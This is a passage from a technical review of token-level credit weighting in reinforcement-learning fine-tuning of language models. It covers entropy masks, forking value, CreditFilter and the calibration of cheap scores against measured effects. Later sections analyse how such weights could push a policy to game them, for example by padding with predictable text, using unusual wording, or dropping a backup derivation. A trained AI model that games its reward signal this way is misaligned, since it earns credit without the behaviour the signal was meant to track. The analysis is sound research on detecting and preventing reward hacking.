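The rule for calling a signal "no better than chance" was also too crude. Haiyue Zhang compared each signal with a shuffled copy of itself and declared no detectable advantage if their confidence intervals overlapped. The judge's correlation with the measured effects was 0.114 (interval 0.027 to 0.168), and the interval for its shuffled copy was −0.049 to 0.117, so the two overlapped. Overlapping intervals don't show that two quantities are equal. For example, two independent estimates of 0.10 ± 0.06 and 0.20 ± 0.06 have overlapping intervals, yet the interval for their difference, 0.10 ± 0.085, excludes zero.

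The revision compares each signal with 10,000 shuffles instead. By this test, the judge's correlation of 0.114 is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0024), but implicit credit's correlation of 0.019 could well be (p = 0.31). The judge may have done better partly by recognising types of action or stages of a task, which the shuffles don't control for. A direct comparison with the single original shuffle remains inconclusive for both signals. The judge's scores therefore contain a little information about which turns mattered, but it's unclear from these data whether implicit credit does.

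### Training tests too small to decide

Haiyue Zhang's training experiments don't settle whether these signals are useful either. The original audit trained policies with seven kinds of credit, including shuffled and inverted versions, and none reliably beat the untrained policy, which completed 54 of 128 test tasks. The smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect ranged from 8 to 36 points, depending on the comparison.

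The amount of training also varied, because turns with zero credit dropped out of the training data. Under the same budget, the number of optimiser steps per round ranged from 8 to 112. The August abstract attributed the differences between the trained policies entirely to this variation. The revision withdraws that explanation because no experiment compared the credit rules while holding the amount of training equal.

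The newer pilot tested whether it helps to tell the scorer how a run ended, by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for six more updates with and without that information.

| Information given to the scorer | Tasks completed at the start | After three updates | After six updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the outcome | 77 of 128 | 72 | 70 |
| Leaves out the outcome | 77 of 128 | 70 | 72 |

The final difference was −1.6 points, with an interval from −10.2 to 7.0. In the run with outcome information, only 7 of 96 groups of rollouts contained both successes and failures, and only 9% of turns received any step-level credit. The outcome information could therefore change very little, so the result is no evidence against using it.

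### Floors, banks and random positions

A replay study should report how closely a second measurement agrees with the first. Repeating the measurement with the same seeds detects rounding differences and, in Matteson's design, takes one extra batch. Repeating it with new seeds also captures sampling error, so that figure is the one to use when comparing a low-compute score with the reference. Haiyue Zhang's computer didn't reproduce runs exactly even with the same seeds, but the two banks used different seeds, so their agreement reflects both sources of error. The measure of agreement should also match the intended use. For example, a training method that keeps the top fifth of steps depends on how much the top fifths from the two measurements overlap, which neither type of correlation measures.

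Steps or actions should be chosen using one bank and evaluated using an independent one. The same applies to thresholds and tuning, since any decision based on a bank can fit its noise.

A claim that a score finds important steps should be tested against random positions, and the replacement action must follow the same rule at both sets of positions. Averaging over all the available positions is better than drawing one at random. Haiyue Zhang's single draw had a success rate of 6.9%, while the average over all four positions was 7.9%. Using the average reduced the confidence score's advantage from 3.3 percentage points to 2.3.

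Such a comparison also needs enough runs, because more continuations can't make up for having few tasks. In Haiyue Zhang's simulations, a comparison using 30 failed runs had a 46% chance of detecting a true 5-point advantage for the confidence score, and one using 80 had a 92% chance. The extra 50 runs would take about 33 hours on the same kind of GPU.

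## Cheap scores calibrated against measured effects

Sampling continuations for every token in a training batch would take far too much compute. But a researcher can do it once for a sample of tokens, then check a low-compute score against the measured effects or choose weights to fit them. The result can depend on how the researcher measures the effects, because some reference tests resemble the score under test.

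### OAR and the second most likely token

The slow version of OAR, based on perturbation, overwrites each token in turn with padding and scores it by the KL divergence between the model's answer distributions before and after the change. The faster gradient version adds a little random noise to the embeddings of all the reasoning tokens at once (an embedding is the vector that represents a token at the model's input). It measures how far the answer distribution moves, then computes how sensitive that movement is to each embedding:

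score(t) = | gradient at token t · embedding of token t |

A single backward pass gives the scores for the whole response. Training with the gradient version took 1.4 times as long per token as plain GRPO, and training with the perturbation version took 4.2 times as long.

Li and colleagues checked the scores with a counterfactual test on Qwen2.5-7B-Base. They replaced a token in a correct response with the model's second most likely choice and let the model finish, always choosing its most likely next token. If the new answer was wrong, they counted the original token as pivotal. In 500 responses, they ranked the tokens by each score and measured recall, the share of pivotal tokens that ranked in the top few per cent. Both versions of OAR had substantially higher recall than entropy at every cut-off, and the perturbation version did best.

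Some of this agreement follows from the design. OAR's perturbation and the reference test both alter one token and check the final answer, while computing entropy changes nothing. The model writes a new ending in the reference test and keeps the old one under OAR, so the test isn't circular. But the reference test swaps in the second most likely token, which the policy may almost never write. Suppose the policy, in the middle of a sum, writes "6" with probability 0.999 and "7" with probability 0.001. Swapping in the "7" ruins the answer, so the "6" counts as pivotal, and overwriting it with padding probably disturbs the answer too. The entropy at that position is only 0.008. Entropy may therefore have low recall partly because the reference includes many tokens where the policy was already nearly certain. Those tokens matter to the answer, but an update can teach the policy very little there.

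The original version of this test, in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2025), was stricter. A token counted as critical only if several of the most likely alternatives were tried and all of them led to a wrong answer. In OAR's version, one wrong answer is enough, even if the third and fourth choices would have worked.

Li and colleagues tried three ways of summarising the model's answer, and the one with the highest recall also gave the highest accuracy on MATH500 (78.4, against 78.0 and 77.3). But how the scores were converted to weights mattered more. OAR reduces the weights of tokens below a threshold and raises those above it. With the same gradient scores, moving the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered accuracy from 78.1 to 74.2. Plain GRPO reached 75.8, so a score that agrees well with measured effects can still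 make training worse.

### Alternatives the policy would actually choose

Drawing the alternatives from the policy avoids the problem of the improbable "7". *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) uses entropy to propose positions, then tests them by substituting other tokens drawn from the policy and generating continuations. This test can reject high-entropy positions where the likely tokens have nearly the same meaning, such as "company" and "company's".

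In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared entropy with the spread of rewards across sampled actions in web search agents. At 294 states from 70 question-answering tasks, they sampled actions from the policy, finished each run by always choosing the most likely token, and calculated the standard deviation of the rewards. More than half of the states had almost no spread, while about a tenth had a standard deviation above 0.4. Entropy was higher at the states with a large spread (p = 0.002). The effect size, a Cliff's delta of 0.42, means that a random high-spread state had higher entropy than a random low-spread one about 71% of the time, ignoring ties. Part of this association is automatic, because a policy that always takes the same action at a state has zero entropy there and little or no spread in reward.

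Jiang and colleagues concluded the opposite from experiments in which they banned tokens, and warned that entropy-based weights could suppress tokens a model needs for reasoning. But they banned each token throughout a response, whereas these weights depend on the entropy at one position. Their results were also very noisy.

Neither high entropy nor the policy's probabilities show which of the available tokens is better. In *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took one position from each of 500 solutions by Qwen3-1.7B. Nearly all of these positions were among the most uncertain 5%. They sampled 128 continuations after each token with a probability of at least 1%. The success rates of the best and worst tokens at a position differed by 7.3 percentage points on average. Much of this may be sampling noise, since five equally good tokens would show a gap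 of about 10 points if all succeeded half the time, and about 6 points if all succeeded 90% of the time.

For pairs of tokens at least eight points apart, the policy's probabilities picked the better token 50.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A small linear model fitted to the policy's internal activations reached 58.7% in its best configuration. Yang and colleagues used a similar model to choose up to 64 tokens per response on 100 problems not used in the fitting. Accuracy rose from 50.2% to 54.5%, with an interval for the gain of 0.6 to 8.3 points. Choosing randomly among the same candidates gave 51.8%.

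Unweighted GRPO also passes a test of this kind. In *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the tokens that GRPO updates made more likely with those they made less likely. They measured a token's value as the expected reward after it minus the expected reward after a different token drawn from the policy. Repeated updates on the same batch kept widening the gap in average value between the two groups. Giving every token in a response equal credit therefore already seems to distinguish between tokens to some extent, through the cancellation described earlier, and a weighted method has to improve on that.

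### Forking value

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, start from a definition of how much the policy's choice at one position matters. The forking value is the variance of the success probability over the next token:

forking value = Σₓ π(x) · (Q(x) − V)²

Here π(x) is the probability that the policy writes token x, Q(x) is the chance of a correct answer after x, and V is that chance before the policy chooses a token. Since Q(x) − V is the token's standard advantage, the forking value is the average squared advantage at that position.

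Suppose the policy is equally likely to write either of two tokens, and succeeds 90% of the time after one and 10% after the other. V is 0.5, so the forking value is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.16. At another position, it is equally likely to write "so" or "thus" and succeeds half the time after either, which gives a forking value of zero. Both positions have an entropy of 0.69 nats, so an entropy mask would treat them the same.

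Forking values along a response have a fixed expected total for each prompt. Let Vₜ be the chance of success just before token t, so that the token changes it by Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ. When we add up all the changes, the intermediate terms cancel and leave R − V₁, the final reward minus the initial chance of success. Each change averages zero given the text before it, so changes at different positions are uncorrelated and their variances add:

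Σₜ E[ forking value at t ] = Var(R) = V₁ · (1 − V₁)

If a response begins with the choice between the 90% and 10% tokens, V₁ is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.25. The first choice contributes 0.16. Later tokens contribute the remaining 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, whichever token the policy writes first. The identity holds on average over many responses to a prompt, not for each one.

The same example shows why forking value is a natural choice of weight. The better token appears in 90% of correct responses and has an advantage of +0.4, while the worse one appears in the other 10% and has an advantage of −0.4. The average advantage at that position is +0.32 in correct responses, which is the forking value divided by V, and −0.32 in wrong ones. For "so" and "thus", the average is zero in both correct and wrong responses. Zhao and colleagues prove that non-negative weights proportional to forking value,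 apart from the division by V, minimise the squared error in the credit given to tokens. They assume that, once the preceding text and the outcome are known, a token's place in the entropy ranking adds no information about its effect, which was approximately true in their data. They acknowledge that the criterion ignores the size and direction of gradients, and that weighting makes the update biased.

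Like resampling, forking value handles combinations of choices badly. If an answer is correct only when two random binary choices match, the second choice gets all the credit.

To avoid running continuations during training, Zhao and colleagues split the forking value into two factors:

forking value = C · κ

The fork probability, C = 1 − Σ π(x)², is the chance that two independent draws of the next token differ. The fork consequence, κ, is half the average squared difference in success between two draws that differ. In the first example, C is 0.5 and κ is ½ × 0.8² = 0.32. For "so" and "thus", C is also 0.5 but κ is zero. C can be computed from the policy's probabilities, but measuring κ requires continuations. Because κ is at most one half, a small C guarantees a small forking value, but the forking value can also be small when C is large. He and colleagues proved a similar one-sided bound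 for entropy.

### Measurements on Qwen3-8B-Base

In the more detailed of two experiments, Zhao and colleagues took 400 correct and 400 wrong responses and ranked the tokens in each by entropy. They sampled positions from 16 bands of the ranking, branched on several next tokens at each position, and ran 48 continuations per branch. The 3.58 million continuations took 6.2 hours on 16 GPUs, about 4% of the time their main training run took on the same number of GPUs.

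They also used a formula that removes sampling noise from the average. Without it, two interchangeable tokens that each succeed half the time would show an average forking value of 0.0026, which is larger than every value for correct responses in this table except the first.

| Entropy rank within the response | Fork probability | Consequence | Forking value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.25% | 0.869 | 0.0095 | 0.0082 |
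| 2.5% to 3.75% | 0.671 | 0.0009 | 0.0006 |
| 10% to 15% | 0.384 | 0.0016 | 0.0006 |
| 20% to 30% | 0.169 | 0.0024 | 0.0004 |
| 60% to 80% | 0.004 | 0.0004 | 0.0000 |

The fork probability falls roughly exponentially down the ranking. The consequence is about six times as large in the top 0.25% of tokens (about two per response) as the average between 2.5% and 20%. Two different draws typically differ in their chance of success by about 14 percentage points in that top group and about 6 points in the middle ranks.

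The measurements are too imprecise to establish that the consequence is roughly flat apart from this peak, as Zhao and colleagues describe it. Beyond the top 20%, the average consequence in correct responses was 2.4 times the level in the middle ranks, with an interval from about 1 to 5, while in wrong responses it was below the middle-rank level. Positions far down the ranking still have little forking value because the policy is nearly certain there. The top fifth of the ranking held 62% of the forking value in correct responses and 82% in wrong ones, which supports the idea behind the 80/20 mask, at least for this model.

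An internal check went less well in the other experiment, which used four branches per position. The measured forking values added up to 2.4 times the total given by the identity for correct responses and 3.0 times for wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues point out that their weights use only the shape of the profile, so a constant error would do no harm. But the error may not be constant, because the four branches covered only 69% and 48% of the policy's probability at the most uncertain positions and nearly all of it at positions far down the ranking.

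### The window and its results

Because the consequence looked flat, CreditFilter leaves it out and weights tokens by a curve fitted to the fork probability alone:

weight = 2^(−q/λ)

Here q is the token's entropy rank within its response, from near 0 for the most uncertain token to 1 for the least, and λ is the increase in q that halves the weight. Zhao and colleagues set λ to 0.10 for correct responses and 0.14 for wrong ones. In a correct response, a token one tenth of the way down the ranking gets a weight of 0.5, and one a fifth of the way down gets 0.25. No token in a correct response gets less than 0.1, which keeps the average weight close to 0.2 for both kinds of response. Because tokens are ranked only within their own response, a long, uncertain answer doesn't lower the weights in a short, confident one.

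The method also damps the advantage of a correct response by multiplying it by the share of its group that failed, so prompts that the policy mostly solves have less influence. It falls back to equal weights when the policy's average entropy becomes very high.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with CreditFilter and DAPO, using three random orders of the training problems. The table gives CreditFilter's lead in percentage points, averaged over three checkpoints near the end of training.

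| Data order | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +4.6 | +9.4 | +10.0 |
| Second | −2.7 | +2.3 | +2.6 |
| Third | +21.2 | +19.7 | +14.8 |
| Average | +7.7 | +10.5 | +9.1 |

The average gain on MATH500 depends heavily on the third order, in which DAPO scored only 66.0. The gain in the other two orders averages about one point. The AIME results are more consistent, and CreditFilter's worst run scored higher than DAPO's best on both exams.

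CreditFilter's responses are longer, so it trained on 2.1 times as many tokens as DAPO in the same number of steps. Zhao and colleagues also continued the DAPO run with the first data order until it had used about as many tokens as CreditFilter had at step 300. CreditFilter then led by 2.1, 4.3 and 4.6 points, about half its lead in the table's first row.

The trained policy also writes 2.8 to 4.3 times as many tokens as DAPO's before first stating its final answer. With responses cut at 4,000 tokens, it did worse than DAPO on all three tests, but with 8,000 it did better. More tokens at test time don't explain the whole lead, because a majority vote over three DAPO answers used more tokens than one CreditFilter answer and still scored 7.4 points lower on AIME 2024.

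### Random and reversed rankings

Zhao and colleagues then changed one component at a time. The second column below shows how closely each weighting matches the measured forking values, first for correct responses and then for wrong ones. The match is a squared cosine, which equals 1 when the two profiles are proportional.

| Version | Match to measured profile | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
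|---|---|---|---|---|
| CreditFilter | 0.61, 0.64 | 87.6 | 33.8 | 27.7 |
| Only the top 20% of each response | 0.40, 0.51 | 85.4 | 38.0 | 28.0 |
| Random ranking | – | 84.9 | 25.5 | 21.7 |
| Ranking across the batch | – | 82.6 | 26.4 | 19.4 |
| Both values of λ doubled | 0.57, 0.48 | 72.2 | 21.8 | 19.0 |
| Equal weights with damping | 0.21, 0.16 | 71.3 | 16.8 | 13.8 |
| Reversed ranking | 0.04, 0.00 | 69.4 | 17.6 | 11.9 |

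Reversing the entropy ranking lowered the score by 18.2 points on MATH500 and 16.2 on AIME 2024, while replacing it with a random ranking lowered the score by 2.7 and 8.3 points. The other 15.5 and 7.9 points are the additional harm from concentrating the update on tokens that the policy was already sure of. A researcher who ran only the reversed control might wrongly credit the entropy ranking with the whole difference. The policy's entropy fell to 0.01 nats in the reversed run, and Zhao and colleagues think the policy stopped exploring.

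The harm from a bad order also inflated the result of Khandoga and colleagues' inversion test, though by much less. A score could pass an inversion test by a wide margin just by avoiding confident tokens, even if it had no information about which uncertain tokens mattered.

The random ranking also beat equal weights with damping by 13.6 points on MATH500 and 8.7 on AIME 2024. Because a random ranking has no information about importance, this gain must come from uneven weighting itself or from luck. Each ablation was run only once, and the three DAPO runs ranged from 66.0 to 85.8 on MATH500, a wider spread than the gap between CreditFilter and its reversed version. CreditFilter's own runs varied by 4.5 points on MATH500 and 8.2 on AIME 2024, so the losses from a random ranking are at most slightly larger than ordinary variation. The reversed result is more convincing because the collapse in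 entropy is a plausible mechanism for it.

Ranking within each response also seems to matter. In Zhao and colleagues' DAPO setup with the 80/20 rule, choosing the top 20% within each response instead of across the batch raised the scores by 8.4, 12.9 and 11.4 points. This fits the earlier concern that a batch-wide cut moves credit between responses. But implementation details had almost as large an effect: training with the mask's released code, which also cuts across responses, gave a MATH500 score 8.6 points higher than the batch-wide rule did in this setup.

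A closer match to the measured profile didn't reliably improve training. Keeping only the top 20% of each response matches the profile less well than the exponential window does, yet over three data orders its accuracy was 4.3 points lower on MATH500, 2.1 points higher on AIME 2024 and almost the same on AIME 2025. Doubling λ matches about as well as keeping the top 20%, but it lowered accuracy by 9 to 15 points. Calibration correctly ruled out the reversed ranking but was a poor guide for choosing among the more reasonable options.

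These runs don't test whether measuring the consequence helps, because every weight depends only on the policy's probabilities or on a random order. Zhao and colleagues calculated that tripling the weight of the top 0.25% of tokens would raise the match to 0.79 for both kinds of response. They left this change out of CreditFilter, but training with it would directly test whether measurement helps.

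### A profile that moves during training

The fork probabilities changed considerably as the policy trained. Zhao and colleagues fitted the curve again at checkpoints every 50 steps.

| Training step | λ, correct responses | λ, wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.218 |
| 200 | 0.099 | 0.223 |
| 300 | 0.053 | 0.327 |
| 400 | 0.054 | 0.341 |

By the end of training, uncertainty in correct responses covered about half as much of the ranking as at the start, and uncertainty in wrong ones covered about twice as much. The fixed window still matched the new curves fairly well, with a squared cosine of at least 0.83. In one run, a version that updates λ during training scored 1.1 points higher on MATH500, 2.9 higher on AIME 2024 and 0.9 lower on AIME 2025. Its λ for wrong responses eventually exceeded 0.28, the value that had done badly when fixed from the first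 step, so a width that suits a late policy can be wrong for an early one.

The curve also differs between models. Among seven other models, λ was between 0.071 and 0.108 for the Qwen models and 0.267 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Zhao and colleagues trained only Qwen3-8B-Base, on one set of maths problems, so it isn't known whether a window fitted to Llama would improve Llama's training.

These later measurements cover only the fork probability. The researchers measured the consequence in detail on the starting policy but didn't repeat that experiment on a trained checkpoint. Their explanation for the fallback is a reason to expect a different result there. They suggest that when average entropy is high, many uncertain tokens are interchangeable wording, in which case the ranking would no longer identify the choices that matter. Repeating the 6.2-hour experiment on a late checkpoint would show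 whether the most uncertain tokens still have the largest effects.

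## How a weight can change what the policy is rewarded for

Training a policy under an importance score can change the scores it receives as well as its answers. A score can create an incentive even when the optimiser treats the weights as constants. The policy will sample different ways of writing a step, and if one gets larger weights than another, the update will treat them differently even when they succeed equally often.

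### The expected update at one position

Consider a single context, meaning the prompt and the text so far, and assume that the current policy wrote the rollouts and that the update involves no clipping. Let π(x) be the probability of next token x, R the final reward, b a constant baseline and w the weight at this position. The update averages w · (R − b) · ∇ log π(x) over everything the policy might write. Since ∇ log π equals ∇π / π, this average is:

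expected update = Σₓ ∇π(x) · M(x), where M(x) = E[ w · (R − b) | x ]

Training makes a token x more likely if M(x) is above the policy's average M, and less likely otherwise. Without weights, M(x) is the chance of success after x minus the baseline.

If the weight depends only on the earlier text, it is the same for every x and moves outside the sum, and the baseline cancels as it does without weights. The policy learns faster or slower in this context, but it learns to prefer the same token. (Contexts share parameters, so uneven speeds can still affect the policy elsewhere.)

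If the weight depends on the sampled token or on later text, it can't be factored out of the average. The update then optimizes a different reward, w · (R − b), and the baseline no longer cancels. With a baseline of 0.5, the reward is half the weight for a correct response and minus half the weight for a wrong one. The policy therefore does best by getting large weights when it is going to be right and small ones when it is going to be wrong.

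### Two styles that succeed equally often

Suppose the policy can continue a solution in either of two styles, one with a weight of 2 and the other with a weight of 1. The style doesn't affect the chance of success, and the group's baseline is 0.5.

| Chance of success from here | M for weight 2 | M for weight 1 | Style that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 × 0.4 = +0.8 | +0.4 | Higher-scoring |
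| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| 0.1 | 2 × (−0.4) = −0.8 | −0.4 | Lower-scoring |

The incentive can also outweigh real differences in accuracy. In the first row, the higher-scoring style would still have the larger M if it succeeded only 71% of the time, since 2 × 0.21 = 0.42. Narrower weights reduce the problem. With weights of 1.1 and 0.9, the higher-scoring style could lose at most about 7 percentage points of accuracy, rather than 20, before training stopped favouring it.

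The incentive arises because GRPO uses one baseline for the whole prompt. Halfway through a response, the policy may be almost certain to succeed or fail, while the baseline is still 0.5. If the baseline were the chance of success from the current context, both styles would have an M of zero in every row.

The favourable and unfavourable contexts partly offset each other. At each position, the chance of success averages to the prompt's overall success rate, which is also the average baseline. If the two styles were equally common everywhere, with the same gap in weight, the pushes would add up to zero. The policy could still learn to use one style when a solution is going well and the other when it is going badly. A net shift towards one style requires an imbalance, such as a larger gap in weight in promising contexts.

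### Response length as a published case

This problem has already arisen with a weight that isn't meant to measure importance. The original GRPO divides by response length, so every token gets a weight of 1/length, which depends on text the policy hadn't yet written when it chose the token. Liu and colleagues point out that this weight penalises long wrong answers less and also favours short correct ones, the same reversal as in the table. They argue that it may explain part of the growth in response length that others had read as a sign of deeper reasoning. They also found the same division in several popular open-source implementations of PPO.

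In the closest published result to the derivation above, Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026, *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*) prove that when several rollouts share an opening, the update to that opening is proportional to the sum of each rollout's weight times its advantage. If the whole group shares the opening, equal weights make this sum zero, but unequal weights generally don't. For example, if the two correct rollouts in the earlier group of eight have 100 tokens each and the six wrong ones have 200, weighting by inverse length gives a sum of 2 × 0.75/100 − 6 × 0.25/200 = +0.0075. The shared opening therefore becomes more likely, even though the group contains no alternative to compare it with. Fontana and colleagues call this "a distinct training signal".

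*Length Value Model* (2026) draws the same distinction for a model that learns to predict response length. Weights that depend only on the current context leave the correct prediction unchanged, while weights that depend on the future shift it. For example, if a response is equally likely to end up 100 or 300 tokens long, the best prediction is the average, 200. Weighting each case by 1/length lowers it to 150.

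The size of the effect depends on the balance between correct and wrong responses. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the length bias has little effect in GRPO because the contributions of correct and wrong responses roughly cancel within a training step. It matters more in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses at once, because correct responses come to dominate the update, which makes the policy's answers shorter.

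Removing the length weight doesn't always stop responses from getting too long, so length evidently depends on more than the incentive this weight creates. Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model once with Dr. GRPO and once with another variant that doesn't divide by each response's length. In both runs, the share of training responses that hit the length limit rose from about 7% to more than 45%.

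### Which scores are exposed

The same test applies to any score that multiplies the advantage. The last column below follows from the derivation and describes contexts where success is more likely than the baseline. The direction reverses where success is less likely.

| Score used as a weight | What it depends on | What training would favour |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy at the position | Earlier text | Nothing new |
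| Entropy rank across a large batch | Earlier text and a threshold set by the batch | Almost nothing new |
| Entropy rank within the response | Earlier and later text | Following an uncertain choice with predictable text |
| Probability of the sampled token, with rare tokens weighted more | The sampled token | Unusual wording |
| Attention received later | Later text | Tokens that later text keeps referring to |
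| Effect of masking on the answer | Later text and the answer | Stating a result once, without a backup |
| Judge's grade | The sampled text, and sometimes the outcome | Wording that the judge likes |

Ranking scores within a response lets the policy change a token's weight by adding other tokens, even if the score would otherwise be safe from manipulation. Under CreditFilter's rule for correct responses, a token ranked 10th of 100 by entropy gets a weight of 0.5. If the policy adds 100 predictable tokens later in the response, that token becomes 10th of 200 and its weight rises to 0.71. Ranking across a batch largely avoids this because one response barely moves the threshold, but it can shift credit between responses.

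Rescaling the weights to average one has a similar effect. *Rethinking Token-Level Policy Optimization for Multimodal Chain-of-Thought* describes such weights as only redistributing credit among tokens. The total for each response stays fixed, but each token's weight depends on the scores of the tokens after it. A token with a raw score of 2 has a weight of 2 if the response averages 1, but a weight of 1 if later text raises the average to 2. The paper's method also mixes the weights with equal credit, which reduces the incentive. An equal mixture would turn weights of 2 and 1 into 1.5 and 1.

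The masking row is awkward for developers who want policies to check their work. A result that appears twice can get a masking score of zero, so a policy that is likely to be right would get larger weights by leaving out the second derivation.

Some methods use this kind of incentive deliberately. *STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) aims to stop the policy's entropy from collapsing during training. Its default method takes the least probable 10% of tokens in responses with positive advantages and multiplies their advantages by 1.1. It leaves wrong responses alone, so the reversal doesn't offset the effect. With a baseline of 0.5 and even odds of success, an ordinary token has an M of zero, while a rare one has 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.025.

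Luo and colleagues found in experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model that even a multiplier of 1.01 slowed the fall in entropy, 1.05 made entropy rise steadily, and 2 made it diverge. They therefore switch the weights off whenever average entropy reaches a target. With this control, the model reached 44.2% accuracy on AIME 2024, compared with 37.1% for the unweighted baseline. Evidently, a small, consistent difference in weights can change a policy's style a great deal over thousands of steps.

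Weights that depend only on whether the answer was right are a harmless exception. They depend on later text, but they can't favour one correct response over another. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that such weights make training maximise an increasing function of the success probability p instead of p itself. For GRPO with its usual division by the standard deviation, the function is close to arcsin √p. This changes how training prioritises different prompts, but the best possible policy still answers every prompt correctly.

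### Scores added to the advantage or reward

An added score still favors the same style when success becomes unlikely. Suppose a method adds 0.2 for the first style in the example and 0.1 for the second. At a 90% chance of success, the values are 0.6 and 0.5, and at 10% they are −0.2 and −0.3. The first style has the higher value in both cases, so the incentive to use it doesn't cancel out across contexts.

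*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) adds scores in this way. It takes token-level rewards from a process reward model, which is trained to score the intermediate steps of a solution. It multiplies these rewards by a coefficient α and adds them to GRPO's advantage. The default α is 1, and the paper recommends a smaller value when the process reward model is less reliable. A smaller α also limits how much accuracy the policy could give up for a higher score.

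ERPO also adds a token-level term, but ties its sign to the outcome. The term depends on how much more likely the sampled token is under the policy than under a frozen reference model. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the term can change the expected update even though no gradient flows through it. When they removed the tie to the outcome in one run, accuracy on AMC23, a set of competition problems, fell to 0%. Without the tie, a token that had become more likely could gain further probability for that reason alone, even when all eight responses in a group had the same reward. In their ordinary runs, nearly half of the groups had identical rewards. They think this feedback plausibly explains the collapse.

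The effect also depends on where a method adds the score. Entropy added to the advantage at its own position depends only on earlier text, so it cancels like any other baseline. A cap tied to the size of the advantage, as in the entropy bonus that OAR's developers used for comparison, makes the cancellation incomplete. If entropy is instead added to the reward, earlier tokens get credit for the uncertainty that follows them, which rewards the policy for writing text that leads to uncertain positions.

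### Clipping, normalisation and the optimiser

Real training departs from the derivation's assumptions. GRPO clips its importance ratio, which removes the gradient for tokens whose probability has already moved too far in the intended direction. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) shows that the ratio and the clipping act as a constant weight on each token. The ratio corrects for stale rollouts, but the clipping depends on the sampled token and so changes the expected update.

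Clipping limits the incentive within a batch, because a token with twice the weight tends to reach the boundary sooner. The next batch resets the boundary, so the push can continue from there. Fontana and colleagues prove that even within a batch, the momentum in AdamW can carry the policy past the boundary after the gradient has vanished.

Dr. GRPO drops both the length weight and the division by the standard deviation, which makes the gradients noisier, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026).

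An imbalance between correct and wrong responses can affect training even where, according to the derivation, it should cancel. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) studies methods that weight successes and failures differently, which leaves each group with a net advantage. In the group of eight, doubling the advantages of the two correct rollouts gives a net advantage of 2 × 1.5 − 6 × 0.25 = +1.5. This raises the probability of the sampled tokens and pushes all the others down slightly. Adam-type optimisers divide each parameter's gradient by its typical size, so these slight pushes become full-sized steps, and rare tokens across the whole vocabulary lose probability. A negative net advantage has the opposite effect, which may be one reason entropy masks preserve entropy when they keep more tokens from wrong responses than from correct ones.

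### Drift without an incentive

Gaming a score means raising or lowering it without the change in behaviour that it was meant to track, and an exposed weight rewards the policy for doing this. A score can also lose its meaning through drift, without any such incentive, because the relation between the score and a token's effect may change as the policy learns. The incentive derived above does not apply to entropy at a position, but the shifting entropy profile in the CreditFilter runs suggests that entropy is still subject to drift.

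Lafuente-Mercado (2026), in *ARCA*, argues that a common way to save memory makes some scores uninformative from the start. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters, called an adapter. Because the adapter changes the model's predictions only slightly, scores based on those predictions mostly reflect the original model. For weights based on surprisal, the negative log-probability of the sampled token, Lafuente-Mercado gives a bound:

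total change in weights ≤ 4Lβ / (total surprisal under the original model)

β is the largest change that the adapter makes to the model's final internal state at any token in the response, and L is the most that the output layer can magnify it. If Lβ is 0.05 and the total surprisal is 100, the weights, which add up to one, can change by at most 0.002 in total. They may still pick out uncertain tokens, but they contain almost no information about what the policy has learned from the task.

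A score that measures how far each token's log-probability has moved from the original model can fail in two ways when the changes are tiny. Suppose the changes at two tokens are 0.00001 and 0.00003. Methods often add a small constant to every score to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 0.001, the weights are 0.495 and 0.505, so the tokens get nearly equal credit. Without it, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75, so one token gets three times the credit of the other because of a difference of only 0.00002.

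Lafuente-Mercado proposes a different score, ARCA, which measures how far the adapter moves the model's internal state at each token. The experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on maths problems for 100 steps with each score, using one random seed. The effective share of tokens is 1 when all tokens have equal weight and 0.05 when 5% of the tokens share all the weight equally.

| Score | Effective share of tokens | Accuracy on 200 problems |
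|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 1.000 | 62.0% |
| Surprisal | 0.052 | 52.0% |
| Fall in entropy after the token | 0.073 | 60.0% |
| Change in log-probability | 0.055 | 56.5% |
| ARCA | 0.334 | 59.0% |

The three older scores concentrated the weight on very few tokens, which Lafuente-Mercado interprets as the predicted failure. But the experiment didn't include full fine-tuning for comparison, so the result doesn't show that LoRA was responsible. Surprisal is usually concentrated anyway, because models are nearly certain of most tokens. ARCA spread the weight more widely, but weighting all tokens equally still gave the best accuracy. ARCA also measures where the adapter acts, which isn't necessarily where a different token would have changed the answer.

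The drop to 52.0% with surprisal has several possible explanations. The weights may be uninformative, they create an incentive because they depend on the sampled token, and concentrating the update on so few tokens adds noise. Comparing the scores with those from an unweighted LoRA run at the same step would help separate these explanations. Drift from LoRA or ordinary learning should appear in both runs, while gaming should appear only in the weighted run, with scores rising in contexts where the policy usually succeeds and falling where it usually fails.

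## Experiments on policies trained against a proxy

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a policy learned to game an importance weight, for instance by adding hesitation words, padding its steps or repeating phrases that attract attention. The nearest case is the growth in response length that Liu and colleagues link to GRPO's division by length, but that weight isn't meant to measure importance. The lack of examples is only weak evidence that importance weights are safe, because most of the training comparisons described so far report accuracy, length and entropy, and very few check whether the scores still match measured effects late in the run.

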